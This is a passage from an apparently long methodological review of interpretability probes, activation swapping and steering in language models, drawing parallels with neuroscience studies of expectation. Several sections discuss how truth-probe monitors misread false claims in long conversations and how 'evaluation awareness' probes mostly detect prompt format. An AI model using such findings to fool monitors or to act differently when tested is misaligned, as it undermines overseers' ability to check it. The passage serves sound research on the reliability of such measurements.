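Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, in which one says it is conscious and the other denies it. The margin swung back and forth as the model took each side. If the model's beliefs had been responding to the arguments, the margin should have depended more on what had been said so far and less on whose turn it was to speak.

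Adding an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers also undid much of the reversal, though the margin did not become positive again. Conversations that Gemma had taken part in had much the same effect as scripts written by another model. None of this is decisive, because a language model's beliefs might change more quickly than a person's, but role-playing explains the argument more naturally.

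The choice of training prompts suggests a more specific version of this explanation, which is that the probe may track what the speaker believes. Someone who plays opposite day still knows the truth, so training on opposite-day prompts separates what is true from what the model should say, but not from what the speaker believes. A probe for the speaker's beliefs would therefore pass both parts of the training. Its reading would then reverse when the speaker became a believer in chakras, stay the same for questions about sound in a vacuum, and change little in response to a story, since storytellers needn't believe their stories. The model might also represent the truth in another direction that this probe did not find. Researchers could look for it by training a probe on true and false replies within many such conversations and testing it on new ones.

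Telling a model to be Darwin had only a small effect on the probe's reading of claims about the aether, so playing a role does not seem to be enough to reverse the probe. Perhaps an instruction to play Darwin marks what follows as pretence, as a request for a story does, whereas in the chakra conversation the assistant makes the strange claims as itself. This is only a conjecture, since the two studies also used different models and questions.

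Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and because they read the activations after supplying the reply, the experiment cannot show that these activations caused the model's answers. Still, the reversal shows that a monitor trained to recognize true claims in short prompts could misclassify false claims in a long conversation.

### Directions that depend on the prompt

The wording of the training prompts can matter even when the labels seem clear. Several groups have tried to measure evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents that someone is testing it. They usually take the average difference in activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six wordings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs, with the same tasks inside every wording.

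Because the tasks are the same, their own contribution m(x) cancels when we subtract. The interaction averages to zero by definition, which leaves

average h(x, test) − average h(x, ordinary) = u(test) − u(ordinary)

The direction therefore consists entirely of the average effects of the two wordings. Some of this may be a general representation of being tested, and some will be specific to the words. When Noël used the same pair of wordings with different tasks, the directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, and 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the pairs.

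The wording can change the result when researchers use such directions to compare models. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 other prompts into tests and ordinary requests. In four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between a model's size and its score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across wordings. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both results are within this range. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

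Using more tasks would not help much, because the models' ranking changes with the wording. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison would need about nine pairs of wordings, even if the true differences between models are as large as the published scores suggest. The exact percentages come from only four models, but two other model families showed the same general pattern. Models may still represent being tested, but a direction from one pair of prompts is a poor measure of it.

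An experiment on expectation needs the same precaution. "A parrot will appear", "Most of these birds are parrots" and "Look out for the parrot" may all create an expectation, but the average change after any one of them also includes the effect of its particular words. An expectation direction built from some wordings should therefore also work for wordings that weren't used to build it.

### Surface features and text-only baselines

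A probe may also succeed for reasons unrelated to the property it is named for. In the set of 400 prompts, the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions and the ordinary requests were messages from real users. Noël found that a classifier that counted words, without access to any model's activations, could separate the two with an AUC of 0.993, because words such as "choices" were enough to identify the tests.

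A text-only baseline like this shows only that a surface feature could have produced the result. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) tested whether one did by rewriting ordinary requests in the format of a benchmark. A standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A new probe, trained on data in which format varied independently of purpose, classified only 7.2% of them as tests and still classified every casually worded test correctly. The original probe had evidently learned to detect the format.

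Probes sometimes do better than text-only baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) examines whether a model's activations indicate what kind of capability a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, probes of Llama 3.1 8B were right about the targeted property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings. This is good evidence that the probes used more information than those baselines could extract, though a better text classifier might narrow the gap.

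Even very simple baselines are worth including. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with classifiers that use only the length of the prompt or the presence of special tokens. In an experiment with pictures, the corresponding baseline is a classifier that receives the whole prompt except the picture. If this classifier can predict whether the bird is an eagle or a parrot, the cue and the bird are correlated in the data, and a probe could do well by detecting the cue alone.

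### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Shuffling the labels shows how well a method scores when there is nothing to find. That score can be above chance, especially if the researcher tries many layers and reports the best one. Noël randomly reversed the "test" and "ordinary" labels, then rebuilt the directions from one of the published studies. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, these meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. Such scores should therefore be compared with those of directions built from shuffled labels by the same procedure.

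*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed a related worry, that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. In its control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model cannot have represented these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe for parts of speech scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, most of its success might be memorisation.

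The comparison is not entirely fair. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task. Pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy for the control task but not for the real one. Researchers still use selectivity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it to track when a model acquires concepts such as parts of speech during training.

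Control tasks are most informative when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce a successful result when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they were detecting more than position.

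Shuffled labels and control tasks cannot show that a probe will keep its meaning when the prompt changes. The first probe in the opposite-day experiment identified correct replies very well in ordinary prompts and would presumably have passed both tests, but the problem appeared only with the new prompt.

### Expected images in the brain

Neuroscientists face similar difficulties when they train classifiers to decode what a person is seeing from brain activity. In *Less Is More*, Kok, Jehee and de Lange (2012) showed people gratings (patches of parallel stripes) and scanned activity in the early visual area V1. Expected gratings evoked less activity than unexpected ones, but a classifier decoded them better. This was true whether or not the expected feature mattered for the task.

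They explained this as sharpening, in which expectation suppresses neurons not tuned to the expected stimulus. Total activity falls, but the remaining activity is more informative. The rival theory is dampening, in which expectation mostly suppresses the neurons tuned to the expected stimulus. It also predicts less activity, but worse decoding. Both are claims about the interaction described above, because the effect of the cue depends on which stimulus follows it.

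Other studies support dampening. *Dampened sensory representations for expected input across the ventral visual stream* found it with pictures of objects, and *The influence of temporal context on vision over multiple time scales* found that unexpected events were encoded more precisely at every time scale it tested. *Prediction error and repetition suppression have distinct effects on neural representations* reports that unexpected gratings produced more selective responses, whereas repeating a grating reduced the response without changing its selectivity. An experiment in which the expected stimuli are also the repeated ones could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

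Sharpening and dampening might both occur, at different moments. McDermott, de Martino and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable dynamic effects of expectation during statistical learning*, recorded electrical brain activity from 31 people while the category of one image predicted the category of the next. They could decode expected categories better than unexpected ones between 123 and 180 milliseconds after the image appeared, and worse between 280 and 296 milliseconds. But the disadvantage was present only near the start of the experiment, and the advantage took about 15 minutes to develop. The advantage therefore came before the disadvantage within a trial but after it over the course of learning, which a simple account of sharpening followed by dampening does not explain.

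Two studies from 2025 found little or no effect of expectation. In one, *Limited Evidence for Probabilistic Cueing Effects on Grating‐Evoked Event‐Related Potentials*, den Ouden, Kashyap and colleagues told 48 people how likely each grating was after each cue, with probabilities from 10% to 90%. Expectation did not change the brain's average electrical response in any comparison. Classifiers decoded gratings with a 10% probability better than those with a 90% probability, but only for about 20 milliseconds.

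That difference may have come from the choice of baseline. Den Ouden and colleagues had subtracted the brain activity just before each grating. If the cue had already evoked a pattern resembling the expected grating, the subtraction would have removed some of the pattern the classifier needed, making expected gratings harder to decode. When they instead used the activity before the cue as the baseline, the difference disappeared. A researcher who subtracts a model's activations for a cue and a blank picture should also report the results without the subtraction.

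Added cue content can also make it look as if expectation sharpened the representation when it didn't. In the earlier example, where the birds score 1 and 3, a parrot cue might raise every score by 0.5 and an eagle cue might lower every score by 0.5. With the threshold still at 2, the classifier would identify 93% of expected birds and 69% of unexpected ones, even though d' is 2 after either cue. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to measure how well the scores separate eagles from parrots within each cue before they compare the cues.

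In *Multimodal evidence challenges the effectiveness of probabilistic cueing for establishing sensory expectations*, Hu, Tran and Rideaux (2025) used cues that correctly predicted the tilt of a pattern 75% of the time. Their 51 participants made larger errors when they reproduced an unexpected tilt because they guessed more often, not because their other responses were less precise. Expectation did not affect how well the tilt could be decoded from brain activity, although the statistical evidence for no effect was weak.

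Hu and colleagues suggest that the cues may not have created an expectation in the visual system about the tilt. They had not told participants what the cues meant, and unexpected tilts did not dilate people's pupils, though surprising events often do. In den Ouden and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people responded faster and more accurately to expected gratings during training, so they had learned the cues. Experiments on models need a similar check. An unchanged probe score is evidence about an expectation's effect only if the cue changes the model's answers or something else shows that the model has taken the cue into account.

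## Cues before and after the input

A cue that comes before a stimulus can affect both how a person senses it and what they decide about it, but one that comes after the stimulus has gone can affect only the decision. In *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, Ji Won Bang and Dobromir Rahnev (2017) used this difference to test whether expectations change what people sense.

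Thirty participants watched 30 striped patches flash by in half a second and judged whether the stripes tilted left or right on average. A cue indicated the more likely answer and was right two times out of three. It came before the patches in some blocks and half a second after them in others, and an uninformative line filled the unused slot. All the patches appeared in the same place, so each one masked the one before it. By the time a late cue arrived, no sensory trace of any single patch should have remained for it to alter.

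Late cues shifted the criterion more than early cues did. It differed by 0.82 between late cues for "left" and late cues for "right", and by 0.46 between the corresponding early cues. An ideal observer would have shifted it by 1.13. Early and late cues did not differ reliably in their effects on sensitivity (d'). Bang and Rahnev also estimated how much each patch and each tilt had influenced the answers. Early cues would have left a distinctive pattern in these estimates if they had distorted only the first few patches or only the nearly upright ones, but the patterns for early and late cues were the same.

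They concluded that expectation changes the criterion and not the sensory signal. The larger effect of the late cues does not establish this, because an early cue might slightly distort the sensory signal from the patches and still influence the decision less, since more time passes before the person answers. A stronger argument is that people who shifted their criterion a lot after early cues also did so after late ones. The correlation was .75, and measurement error would have limited it to about .82 even if the two effects were identical. But some people may trust cues more than others, which would produce a correlation even if early and late cues worked differently.

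The experiment also depends on the masks having erased participants' memory of the stripes. A participant who no longer has a trace of any single patch may still remember roughly how the stripes tilted, and a late cue might change that memory.

### Why a late cue cannot change the input's activations

Part of this reasoning holds exactly in a transformer with a causal mask. Suppose a picture of a bird comes before a sentence about parrots.

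1. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token at that position and its place in the sequence. For a picture, the token is a vector from the vision encoder.
2. Each layer computes a position's new vector from the vectors at that position and earlier ones.
3. After the first layer, a position's vector therefore depends only on the tokens up to that position. The second layer combines only vectors of this kind, so the same is true after the second layer, and so on up to the last.
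4. The sentence about parrots comes after every position of the picture.

So the activations at the picture's positions are the same whatever the sentence says. Software for running language models relies on this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that programs can store the results attention computes from earlier tokens and reuse them for every new token, because those results never change.

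In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen3-VL-8B a picture of a living room and asked either what sport was on the television or what the cat was doing. When the question came after the picture, the picture's activations had a cosine similarity of 1.000 between the two questions in every layer. When the question came first, the similarity fell to 0.825 by the final layer.

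Putting a question before the picture changed the activations relative to the picture alone, but 92–96% of that change was common to both questions. The part specific to each question was spread across the picture rather than concentrated on the television or the cat, although the logit lens did show differences at those objects. This result comes from only one picture, but it shows why an early cue should be compared with a neutral sentence rather than with the picture alone.

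If a cue after the picture makes "parrot" more probable, then a model can show a bias of that size without any change to the activations at the picture's positions. A cue before the picture may work differently even if it has the same effect, because it can also change those activations.

### What a late cue can still change

A late cue could also affect more than the decision. Bang and Rahnev used masks to remove the patches before the late cue arrived, but a transformer keeps the picture's activations, and every later position can read them in every layer. A late sentence about parrots could make the model read more from the bird's beak. It could also lead the question's positions to form a description of the bird that is more parrot-like than the one at the picture's positions. That description would be a top-down effect on the representation, at positions the argument doesn't cover.

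Reading comprehension experiments show how much this second encoding can matter. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 language models a passage, a question and four answer options. The models answered 69.3% of questions correctly when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came last. When the passage comes last, the causal mask keeps information about it out of the options' activations, so the model has to compare the two at later positions. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points, because the activations of the new copies could contain information about the passage. The gap between the two orders was at most 2.3 points in models whose encoders let every token attend to every other.

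Letting the models reason in writing before they answered reduced the gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points. Each word a model writes adds a position that can attend to the whole prompt. If a model describes the bird in writing after a late cue, its description may therefore reflect a new encoding of the picture, influenced by the cue. Measuring the log-odds directly after the prompt limits this, but the model can still re-encode the picture at the positions of the cue and the question.

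Distance also complicates comparisons of early and late cues. In Abhinandan and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-VL, a picture takes up about 2,300 positions, so text before the picture is far from the answer position. On a difficult set of questions about pictures, the model got 35.1% of the groups of questions entirely right when the question came last and 27.0% when it came first. The answer position's attention to the question peaked at 0.148 when the question came last and 0.068 when it came first.

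Attention weights alone don't show what the model used, so Abhinandan and colleagues also blocked the answer position from attending to the question. This reduced accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last and had no reliable effect when it came first. An early cue may therefore have a weaker direct influence on the answer because it is farther from it. Even if an early cue's total effect is smaller than a late cue's, it could still have changed how the model represents the picture.

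Repeating the cue reduces this problem. Suppose one prompt has the sentence about parrots both before and after the picture, and another replaces the first copy with a neutral sentence. Both prompts have a cue close to the answer, so any difference in the answers must come from the early sentence. Results from Abhinandan and colleagues suggest that this would work. When they asked the question both before and after the picture, the picture's activations were the same as when the question came only before it, but the answer position's peak attention to the question rose to 0.144.

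The argument fails if the picture can attend to later text. Gemma 3 masks that attention, but *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a model whose image tokens can attend to the whole prompt, including a question that comes after the picture. Its developers chose this design so that the question could influence how the image tokens are processed, and it performed clearly better than the versions with causal masks they tried. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) measured attention in PaliGemma2-10B, a larger model of the same family. The average attention weight from an image position was about 0.06 to a text position and about 0.0005 to another image position. In such a model, a late cue can change the picture's activations as easily as an early one.

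The usual kind of vision encoder has the opposite problem, because neither an early nor a late cue can change its output. Showing that a cue leaves that output unchanged is therefore no evidence about expectation. A learned expectation might still affect the encoder, but changing the order of the prompt would not reveal it.

### Swapping the activations at the input positions

A more direct test uses an early cue and replaces the picture's activations. Suppose the log-odds of "parrot" against "eagle" are −1 when a neutral sentence comes before the picture and +1 when a sentence of the same length about parrots does. The experimenter records the activations at the picture's positions in every layer of both runs. They then run the cued prompt with the picture's activations from the neutral run, and the neutral prompt with the picture's activations from the cued run. The clearest possible outcomes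 are these:

| Cued prompt, neutral picture activations | Neutral prompt, cued picture activations | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | The cue has its effect without the picture's positions |
| −1 | +1 | The picture's positions carry the whole effect |
| +1 | +1 | Either route is enough without the other |
| −1 | −1 | The effect needs both routes |

Most real results will fall in between. If the two swaps give +0.6 and −0.8, for example, the cue produces 1.6 points of its 2-point effect when the picture's positions are left unchanged, and changing those positions alone produces 0.2. The remaining 0.2 appears only when both change.

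The first outcome in the table rules out changed activations at the picture's positions as the explanation. As with blocking, the experimenter still has to freeze the attention weights at later positions to find out whether the cue changed which information those positions get from the picture.

The second outcome may only reflect added cue content. To check, the experimenter can calculate the average change the cue produces in the activations for other pictures and add it to the neutral activations for this one. If this has the same effect on the answer as the cue, the effect doesn't depend on the picture.

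Blocking the picture's attention to the cue forces the model to redistribute that attention among other positions. Swapping avoids this because the replacement activations come from a run that the model completed normally, although combining the two runs is still artificial. Swapping also offers a simple check of the software. If the cue comes after the picture, swapping the picture's activations should make no difference beyond rounding error. A larger difference means that either the code has a bug or the model's mask is not causal.

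Ok and Lee tried a version of this test on the answer options. They took the options' middle- and later-layer activations from the prompt with the passage first and inserted them into the prompt with the passage last. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points, about two-fifths of the gap between the two orders, so the options' activations affected the answers. However, the inserted activations added information from the passage, not an expectation about which answer was likely.

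Swapping the activation at the answer position instead is much less informative. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, compared prompts that put the picture first with prompts that put the question first. They copied the activation at the last position from the picture-first prompt into the question-first prompt, one layer at a time. In InternVL2-8B, this corrected few answers before layer 17 and many more from around layers 18 to 20. The result shows at which layers the last position contains the information needed for a better answer. It doesn't show whether the difference began in the picture, in what the model read from the picture, or in the question, because all three have to reach the last position to affect the answer.

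Wang and colleagues left the picture's activations unchanged and blocked the words of the answer from attending to selected parts of the picture, such as those that identify an animal as a peacock. In two examples they show, this moved the model's answers in the same direction as adding solved examples to the prompt. So a model's answer can depend less on a learned expectation while the picture's positions still represent the animal in the same way.

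### Instructions and the text they apply to

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, compared the effects of instructions at the input and the output. They gave models from the Llama-3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families five tasks of 5,000 items each. The models had to judge whether a text was grammatical, contained stereotypes, reasoned coherently, fitted common knowledge about the world or drew the right conclusion about a story.

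Waldis and colleagues put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four solved examples. At each layer, they trained probes to predict the correct judgment from activations averaged over the text's positions, and did the same for the output positions. Across the three arrangements, probe accuracy varied by at most ±0.7 percentage points at the text and ±2.2 at the output. When the instruction came after the text, the causal mask prevented it from affecting the text's activations. Giving the model the task in advance therefore made little difference to how well a probe could recover the correct judgment from the text's activations.

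Probe accuracy at the output also had a correlation of 0.62 with the accuracy of the models' answers, compared with −0.15 for probe accuracy at the text. These correlations compare models, tasks and arrangements, but for individual items, the text probe was positively correlated with the answers in every task, from 0.15 for the stories to 0.37 for grammar. The output probe's correlation was always higher.

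Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention to the instruction when it came first. Answer accuracy fell by 4.0 points when they blocked attention only for the text's positions, and by 58.0 points when they blocked it for all later positions. Probe accuracy at the text fell by only 0.8 points in both cases.

The 58-point drop greatly exaggerates how much the instruction helps a model to judge the text. Accuracy was about 66% before the intervention, so it must have fallen to about 8%, even though guessing "yes" or "no" would be right half the time. The models must often have given neither answer, presumably because the instruction to answer "yes" or "no" was no longer available. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the drop as an upper bound. The 4-point drop is more useful, because the instruction was still available when the models produced their answers. It suggests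 that the instruction's effect on the text's activations contributes a little to the answers.

Stable probe accuracy also doesn't mean the activations stayed the same, because a probe trained with the instruction in place can adjust to anything the instruction adds to the activations for every text. Song, Lepori and Pavlick found that a question before a picture marks the relevant object, which is compatible with this result because marking an object need not make any of its properties easier to decode.

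### Swapping between two versions of a model

Laubrock studied the effects of post-training by swapping activations between two versions of the same model given the same prompt. These were usually the base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example dialogues. When the models judged who had written the textbook summaries, fine-tuning reduced the d' of the answers from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus and from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2.

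First, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version with the upper layers of the other, a method called model stitching. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, d' was 0.59, so the upper layers of the fine-tuned model did not cause the decline. The opposite combination had a d' of −0.50, far below either original. This means the combination has effects of its own, so stitching is only a rough guide to where the change occurs. The lower layers also process every position in the prompt, so finding that they matter doesn't show whether the text or something else in the prompt was affected.

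To test the positions separately, Laubrock replaced the activations at one set of positions in one layer. At layer 16, exchanging the text's activations had almost no effect in either model, but exchanging those after the text, where the question and answer prompt were, transferred the whole change. This looks like strong evidence that fine-tuning altered only what the models did with the text.

The lower layers complicate this conclusion. In Apertus, inserting the fine-tuned model's text activations into the base model at layers 2 to 12 transferred 22–46% of the decline. Inserting the base model's text activations into the fine-tuned model at layers 4 to 12 transferred 30–64% of the difference. From layer 14 onwards, the text's activations had no effect. In OLMo 2, they had no effect at any layer.

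When the models judged whether negated statements were true, the activations for the statement mattered most in OLMo 2. Fine-tuning raised its d' from 0.34 to 3.09 on the 100 pairs of statements in this experiment. Inserting only the fine-tuned model's activations for the statement into the base model produced 82% of that improvement at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onwards. The largest share at any layer was 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B.

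The share falls in higher layers because information from the statement has already reached later positions. If an experimenter replaces the statement's activations only at layer 20, the answer position still holds information from the original activations in layers 1 to 19. Replacing activations in a single layer can therefore miss an effect that began at the input, and Laubrock's first experiments with negated statements, at layers 8 and 16, missed most of it. For the same reason, a large effect from the positions after the statement doesn't show that the change began there. Replacing the input's activations in every layer at once would avoid this problem, but Laubrock didn't do this.

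The Gemma 3 4B results show why experimenters should also swap activations in both directions. Putting the post-trained model's activations for the statement into the base model improved it only slightly, but putting the base model's into the post-trained model reduced its d' from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11. The post-trained model therefore depended heavily on its changed activations, which were nearly useless without the rest of that model. The base versions of both Gemma models gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False", so these results are less secure than those for OLMo 2.

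In these prompts, the question came before the statement, so the OLMo 2 result could have come from the model using the question better while processing the statement. Laubrock tested this by putting the statement first. The causal mask then prevented the question from affecting the statement's activations, but those activations still transferred up to 75% of the improvement. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement even before it has processed the question.

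### How far these results apply to expectations

Neither an instruction nor post-training is an expectation. The instruction "Is this sentence grammatical?" specifies what a model should judge but not which answer is more likely, and it contains little that could make a sentence look more or less grammatical. Attention heads could, however, copy information from the word "parrot" to the bird's position. An early parrot cue might therefore change the input's activations more than Waldis and colleagues' instructions did. Long conversations reversed the results of Lampinen and colleagues' truth probe on the replies that followed, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

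Post-training is even less like a cue. It changes the weights that process the input, so it can alter the input's activations even if nothing comes before the input, and putting the rest of the prompt last doesn't prevent this. Laubrock's finding that the text's activations mattered in the lower layers therefore isn't evidence that an expectation would change them. The base-rate sentences in the same study did create expectations, and they mainly moved the criterion, but the swaps compared versions of a model, not prompts with different base rates. The finding about layers still applies to cues, because later positions read a cued picture as they would any other input. An experiment that swaps a picture's activations only halfway up the network could find no effect even if the cue had changed how the model represented the bird.

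## Steering: when the intervention supplies the answer itself

Swapping activations transfers everything that differs between two runs, whereas steering adds a single direction, whose strength the experimenter can vary while keeping the prompt the same. Experimenters could use this to test whether a stronger expectation changes how a model represents an unchanged picture. But a vector for parrots can also make a model say "parrot" without changing how it represents the bird, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the representation changed.

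### Building an expectation vector

The usual steering vector is a difference between average activations at one layer, for two sets of prompts that differ in one respect:

v = average h(prompts with the concept) − average h(prompts without it)

Experimenters add αv to the activation h at chosen positions in a new prompt, where α sets the strength. For an expectation about parrots, one set of prompts might state that most birds in a collection are parrots, and the other that most are eagles. As with probe directions, both sets need several wordings.

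What the experiment can show depends on where the vector is added. If the experimenter adds αv at the picture's positions and reads those positions with a probe whose weight vector is w, the added vector alone raises the probe's score by α w·v for every picture, even a blank one. Adding the vector only to a neutral sentence before the picture is more informative, because any change at the picture's positions must then have come through attention heads, as the effect of a real cue would. The experimenter can then separate added cue content from a change in the gap between eagles and parrots, just as with a written cue.

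### Side effects and their controls

A vector for parrots usually makes the word "parrot" more probable. Any part of αv that later layers don't remove reaches the output. If u(parrot) and u(eagle) are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two words, steering at the answer position adds roughly

α · [u(parrot) − u(eagle)] · v

to the log-odds of "parrot", ignoring the rescaling before the output. Limiting the steering to the input positions removes this shortcut, although attention heads can still carry the vector's content to the answer position. It also helps to ask for an answer that doesn't name the concept, such as the number of a bird in a shuffled list.

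Steering may also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. The usual control is to apply the same vector while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no".

A strong steering vector can push activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. Experimenters often check for this with random vectors of the same length, but this control is weak because a random direction barely overlaps with the directions that later layers respond to. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically only about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A stricter control uses vectors for unrelated concepts and adjusts their strength until they disturb the model as much as the original vector does, for example until they reduce its accuracy on easy questions by the same amount.

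Many experiments also leave the vector on while the model writes its answer. This pushes the output toward the concept again at every word, which switching the vector off before the answer begins would prevent. It also lets the model draw conclusions from what it has already written under the vector's influence, which scoring only the first word would prevent.

### Injected concepts

Researchers have examined these problems most closely in concept injection, which tests whether a model can report that someone has steered it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into them on half the trials, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. On injection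 trials, the vector was added to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and then named the right concept in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials. The concept vectors didn't increase the share of "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Random vectors had no effect until they were scaled to the length of a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and even then they produced reports in only 9 of 100 trials.

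A vector might also favour "yes" because that answer gives the model a chance to mention the concept. To test this, Lindsey invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The model still reported an injection in 18% of 50 trials. The report is more interesting than any mention of the concept, because we would expect a model still steered towards bread to mention bread.

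### Reporting an injection without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Detection peaked at 53.9% of coherent answers in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama, both when the concept was injected at layer 30. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 control runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false-alarm rates of a few percent remain possible. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

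The steered model again showed little bias towards "yes" on most unrelated questions, but it did show one on a control closer to the original question. Lederman and Mahowald steered a model while showing it a transcript in which a researcher questions another model, then asked whether that other model had received an injection. The steered model had no evidence about this, yet at many layers it said "yes" as often as when asked about itself. At those layers, the vector seems to push the model towards "yes" on questions about injections in general.

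The bias persisted at the layers where first-person reports were more common. With injection at layer 30 and the highest strength, Qwen claimed in 29% of answers that it could feel hands and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates are below the detection rate at that layer, so the bias probably doesn't explain all the reports, but it could explain a substantial share.

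Lederman and Mahowald originally took the gap between first and third person at early layers as evidence that the models had direct access to their own states. They lost confidence in this when they put the first-person question into a similarly long transcript and reports at those layers became rare too. Prompt length had apparently caused much of the gap.

The models' mistakes suggest that they detected an injection without identifying its content. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word, so it seems to have used a default answer. If it had access to the injection's content, we would expect more of its mistakes to resemble the injected concept.

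This argument is a little weaker than it looks because the grader counted related concepts, such as "birds" for "sparrow", as correct. The wrong guesses were therefore unrelated almost by definition. But correct answers were uncommon even by this lenient standard, so related guesses cannot have been common.

Switching the vector off at the end of the prompt hardly changed Qwen's detection rate, but for injections at layer 50 or later, Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often. With the vector left on, wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 for injections at layer 35. Leaving the vector on apparently helped the model name the concept after it had already reported an injection.

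### What a prompted word adds to a report

In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." For a priming experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced that reply with the name of the concept they were about to inject, such as "Bread." The word alone produced no false reports of an injection. When they also injected the concept, the word raised identification more than detection at every layer in both models.

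In Llama, with injection at layer 40, detection rose from 28.7% to 36.5% and correct identification from 8.1% to 17.4%. The share of detections that included the right name rose from 28% to 48%. Identification also rose more in log-odds, by about 0.87 compared with about 0.36 for detection, so its lower starting point doesn't explain the difference. In Qwen, the largest increases were 11.4 percentage points for detection and 17.7 for identification, at different layers.

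Here, expectation affected the report. The prompted word made one answer more available, and the models used it to name what they had detected. So a correct name is weak evidence that a model got the name from the injected activations. Similarly, a model might represent only that something is on the pirate's shoulder and take the word "parrot" from the prompt.

The experiment doesn't show whether the word also helped the models recognise the injected concept, because the word and the concept always matched. A bias towards saying "bread" would look like better identification whenever bread was the right answer. An experimenter could distinguish bias from better recognition by prompting with "bread" and injecting "aquariums". A simple bias would still make the model answer "bread" more often, whereas a word that only helped recognition would have little effect.

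### Reports that bypass the state

Morris and Plunkett describe a more general problem, which they call causal bypassing. As *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains, an intervention may cause an accurate self-report by a path that doesn't pass through the state the report describes. Suppose an experimenter uses a vector to steer a model towards sadness, and the model says that it is sad. The vector may have created an internal state that the model then reported, or it may have directly made the word "sad" more probable. In both cases, the report is accurate and the vector caused it.

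Morris and Plunkett consider the detection question the strongest existing test against bypassing, because a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. This is a good reason to give detection more weight than identification. But the third-person results show that a vector can make a model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about injections even without that connection, so detection also needs closely matched controls.

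Numerical ratings have a similar weakness. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that steering along emotional directions changed models' ratings of their own states as expected, which suggests that the states influence the ratings. But the ratings were not specific to the state being rated, and there was no strong evidence that they tracked the state the model was in before it was asked. Asking a model about its expectations could similarly create the state it then reports.

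### Can uncertainty explain the reports?

Sridharan, in *Introspection or entropy?*, proposes that injection simply makes a model less certain. If L is the log-odds of "yes" against "no" without steering, injection might shrink it towards zero:

L(steered) = k · L, with k between 0 and 1

Confident "no" answers would then shift towards "yes", and vice versa. The usual controls can miss this. Suppose k is 0.5, so that the log-odds are halved. A question that starts at log-odds of −6 moves to −3, which raises the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 4.7%. A question that starts at −2 moves to −1, which raises the probability from 12% to 27%. The second question seems more sensitive to injection, although the first had the larger shift in log-odds. Control questions therefore need to start from about the same log-odds as the question about injection.

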